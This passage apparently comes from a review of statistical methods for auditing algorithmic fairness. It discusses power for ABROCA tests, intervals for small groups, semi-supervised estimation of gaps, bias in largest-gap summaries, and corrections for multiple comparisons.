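Education researchers often audit models on a few hundred students. Many use ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, which captures differences at every decision threshold. Sampling error makes ABROCA positive even for a fair model, as it does for an absolute gap. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers simulated ABROCA's distribution when both groups had the same AUC, and none of the four standard distributions he tried fitted. The closest, the Weibull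 distribution, fitted poorly in the tails, which determine p-values.

Borchers proposes a permutation test. In his simulations, a test set of 1,000 students split equally between two groups gave 80% power only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. For a difference of 0.05, even 2,000 students were too few. When 90% of students belonged to one group or had the same outcome, power was low even with 2,000 students and a difference of 0.1. Test sets in higher education rarely exceed 2,000 students, so many published findings of "no bias" are weak evidence that no gap exists. Borchers studied only separate test sets, not cross-validation. His test also simply shuffles the group labels, which is unreliable if base rates differ between groups.

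Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, simulated fair classifiers by flipping each student's true outcome with the same probability. In one setting, with 1,000 students, 30% positives and a 10% error rate, they compared a group of ten students with everyone else. The middle 90% of the gaps in false positive rates ran from −0.115 to 0.188, so an auditor could have reported a serious bias in either direction when there was none.

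They then trained a model to predict graduation for 3,630 Portuguese students. The false positive rate was 0.063 higher for women than for men, with a 95% interval from −0.028 to 0.153. They calculated this interval with Newcombe's method, which works better than the normal approximation for small groups. The gap in AUC was 0.032, with a bootstrap interval from −0.004 to 0.069. That interval looks too narrow because the researchers resampled all 3,630 students, including the 70% used to train the model. A standard formula would give an interval from about −0.03 to 0.10 for the roughly 1,089 students in the test set.

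Choi and colleagues recommend reporting intervals instead of p-values and using the bootstrap when researchers cannot collect more data on a small group. The bootstrap is reasonable for a group of moderate size, but it cannot supply the information missing from a group as small as the two girls in the Adult Income data.

### Gaining precision from unlabelled records

Sometimes an auditor has many records but knows the true outcome for only a few. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) uses the unlabelled records to make the estimated gap more precise. Its method for true positive rates has three steps.

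1. Within each group, use the labelled records to predict the probability of a positive outcome from the audited model's score, its decision, and other details such as age.
2. Apply these predictions to the unlabelled records.
3. Add up the predicted probabilities for the people the audited model classed as positive, and divide by the total for everyone in the group.

In large samples, the estimate remains accurate even if the prediction model in step 1 is imperfect, provided that the prediction model includes the audited model's score and decision. An older method relies on a specific assumption about the scores. When Gao and Gronsbell simulated data that violated this assumption, the older method's 95% intervals contained the true gap about 70% of the time with 400 labelled records and less than 40% of the time with 1,000. Coverage fell because the extra labels narrowed the intervals, which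 were still centred on the wrong value.

They applied their method to a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries, using 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. The method reduced the variance of the estimated gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, and by about half across this audit and one of chest X-rays. A 43.5% reduction in variance lowers the standard error by about a quarter, which would lower the smallest detectable gap from 12 points to about nine. Neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate differed significantly by race in the depression audit.

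The gain depends on the labelled records being a random sample. The lender could not use this method to fill in repayment outcomes for rejected applicants, because those outcomes are missing due to the rejection. The method also treats the audited model as fixed and trained on other data, so it does not account for variation from retraining.

### Why the largest gap is too large

With many groups, evaluators often report the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups. This overstates the true difference, because groups end up at the extremes partly through sampling error. Suppose ten groups have 100 positives each and the same underlying true positive rate of 0.8. Each measured rate has a standard error of 0.04, and the highest and lowest will differ by about 0.12 on average. With twenty groups, the average difference is about 0.15.

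An ordinary two-proportion test on the two most extreme of ten groups would be misleading. Its threshold for significance is a difference of about 0.11, but the threshold rises to about 0.18 when the test accounts for how those two groups were chosen.

Lum and colleagues show that several common summaries have this upward bias. It makes comparisons unreliable, because a model may seem to vary more by language than by age just because there are more languages, or fewer people speak each one. For the variance of the rates across groups, they give an exact expression:

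expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

In the example, the true variance is zero but the measured variance averages 0.0016. The natural correction subtracts the average squared standard error. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces this correction to Cochran's 1954 work and follows the convention of replacing negative results with zero. That convention brings back a small upward bias.

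Bootstrapping the corrected variance adds a second layer of sampling error. In the example, the variance averages about 0.0032 across resamples, and subtracting one correction still leaves 0.0016. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract a correction for each layer. Dropping small groups would also reduce the bias, but it would leave out people who may already be marginalised.

### Many tests, many false positives

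An audit of four metrics on five models involves 20 tests. If every model were fair and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Tests on the same people are rarely independent, which changes this probability, but one test in 20 is still expected to give a false positive. Published studies easily run that many tests. Uddin and colleagues tried six algorithms on five datasets, and Joshi tested four models under many definitions of fairness. The SAFER paper includes an audit of about 221 subgroups in Adult Income, so about 11 would be significant by chance even if the model treated every group equally.

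The Bonferroni correction, which Joshi applied to equalized odds, divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/20 = 0.0025. It limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, even when the tests are dependent. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

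The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported gaps. For a limit of 5%, the evaluator sorts the 20 p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most k × 0.0025, and reports the gaps with the k smallest p-values. If the five smallest are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05, the evaluator reports the first four gaps, because 0.009 is below 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01 and every larger p-value is above its threshold.

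| Method | What it limits to 5% | Gaps reported |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | False positives in each test | 5 |
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false positive | 1 |
| Holm | Chance of any false positive | 1 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Expected share of false positives among reported gaps | 4 |

After this last correction, an average of about 61 of the 221 Adult Income subgroups still had significant gaps in true positive rates. Wang notes that the correction is most reliable when the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

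All these corrections reduce power. With 100 positives in one group and 1,000 in the other, Bonferroni for 20 tests raises the detectable gap from about 12 points to 16, and the chance of finding a 12-point gap falls from 80% to about 41%. Benjamini-Hochberg loses less power when many gaps are real, but hardly differs from Bonferroni when only one is. A developer could therefore hide a real gap by adding irrelevant comparisons to an audit. Wang recommends choosing a few primary comparisons in advance, correcting for those, and treating everything else as exploratory until new data confirm it.

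Corrections for multiple comparisons also assume that each p-value is valid. With enough overlapping splits, a naive t-test could produce a p-value so small that it stays significant after any correction.

Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple comparisons when a model must pass all of them. A model with an excessive gap in any group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, so its chance of passing every test is no higher. But a fair model with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only about a 1% chance of passing them all.
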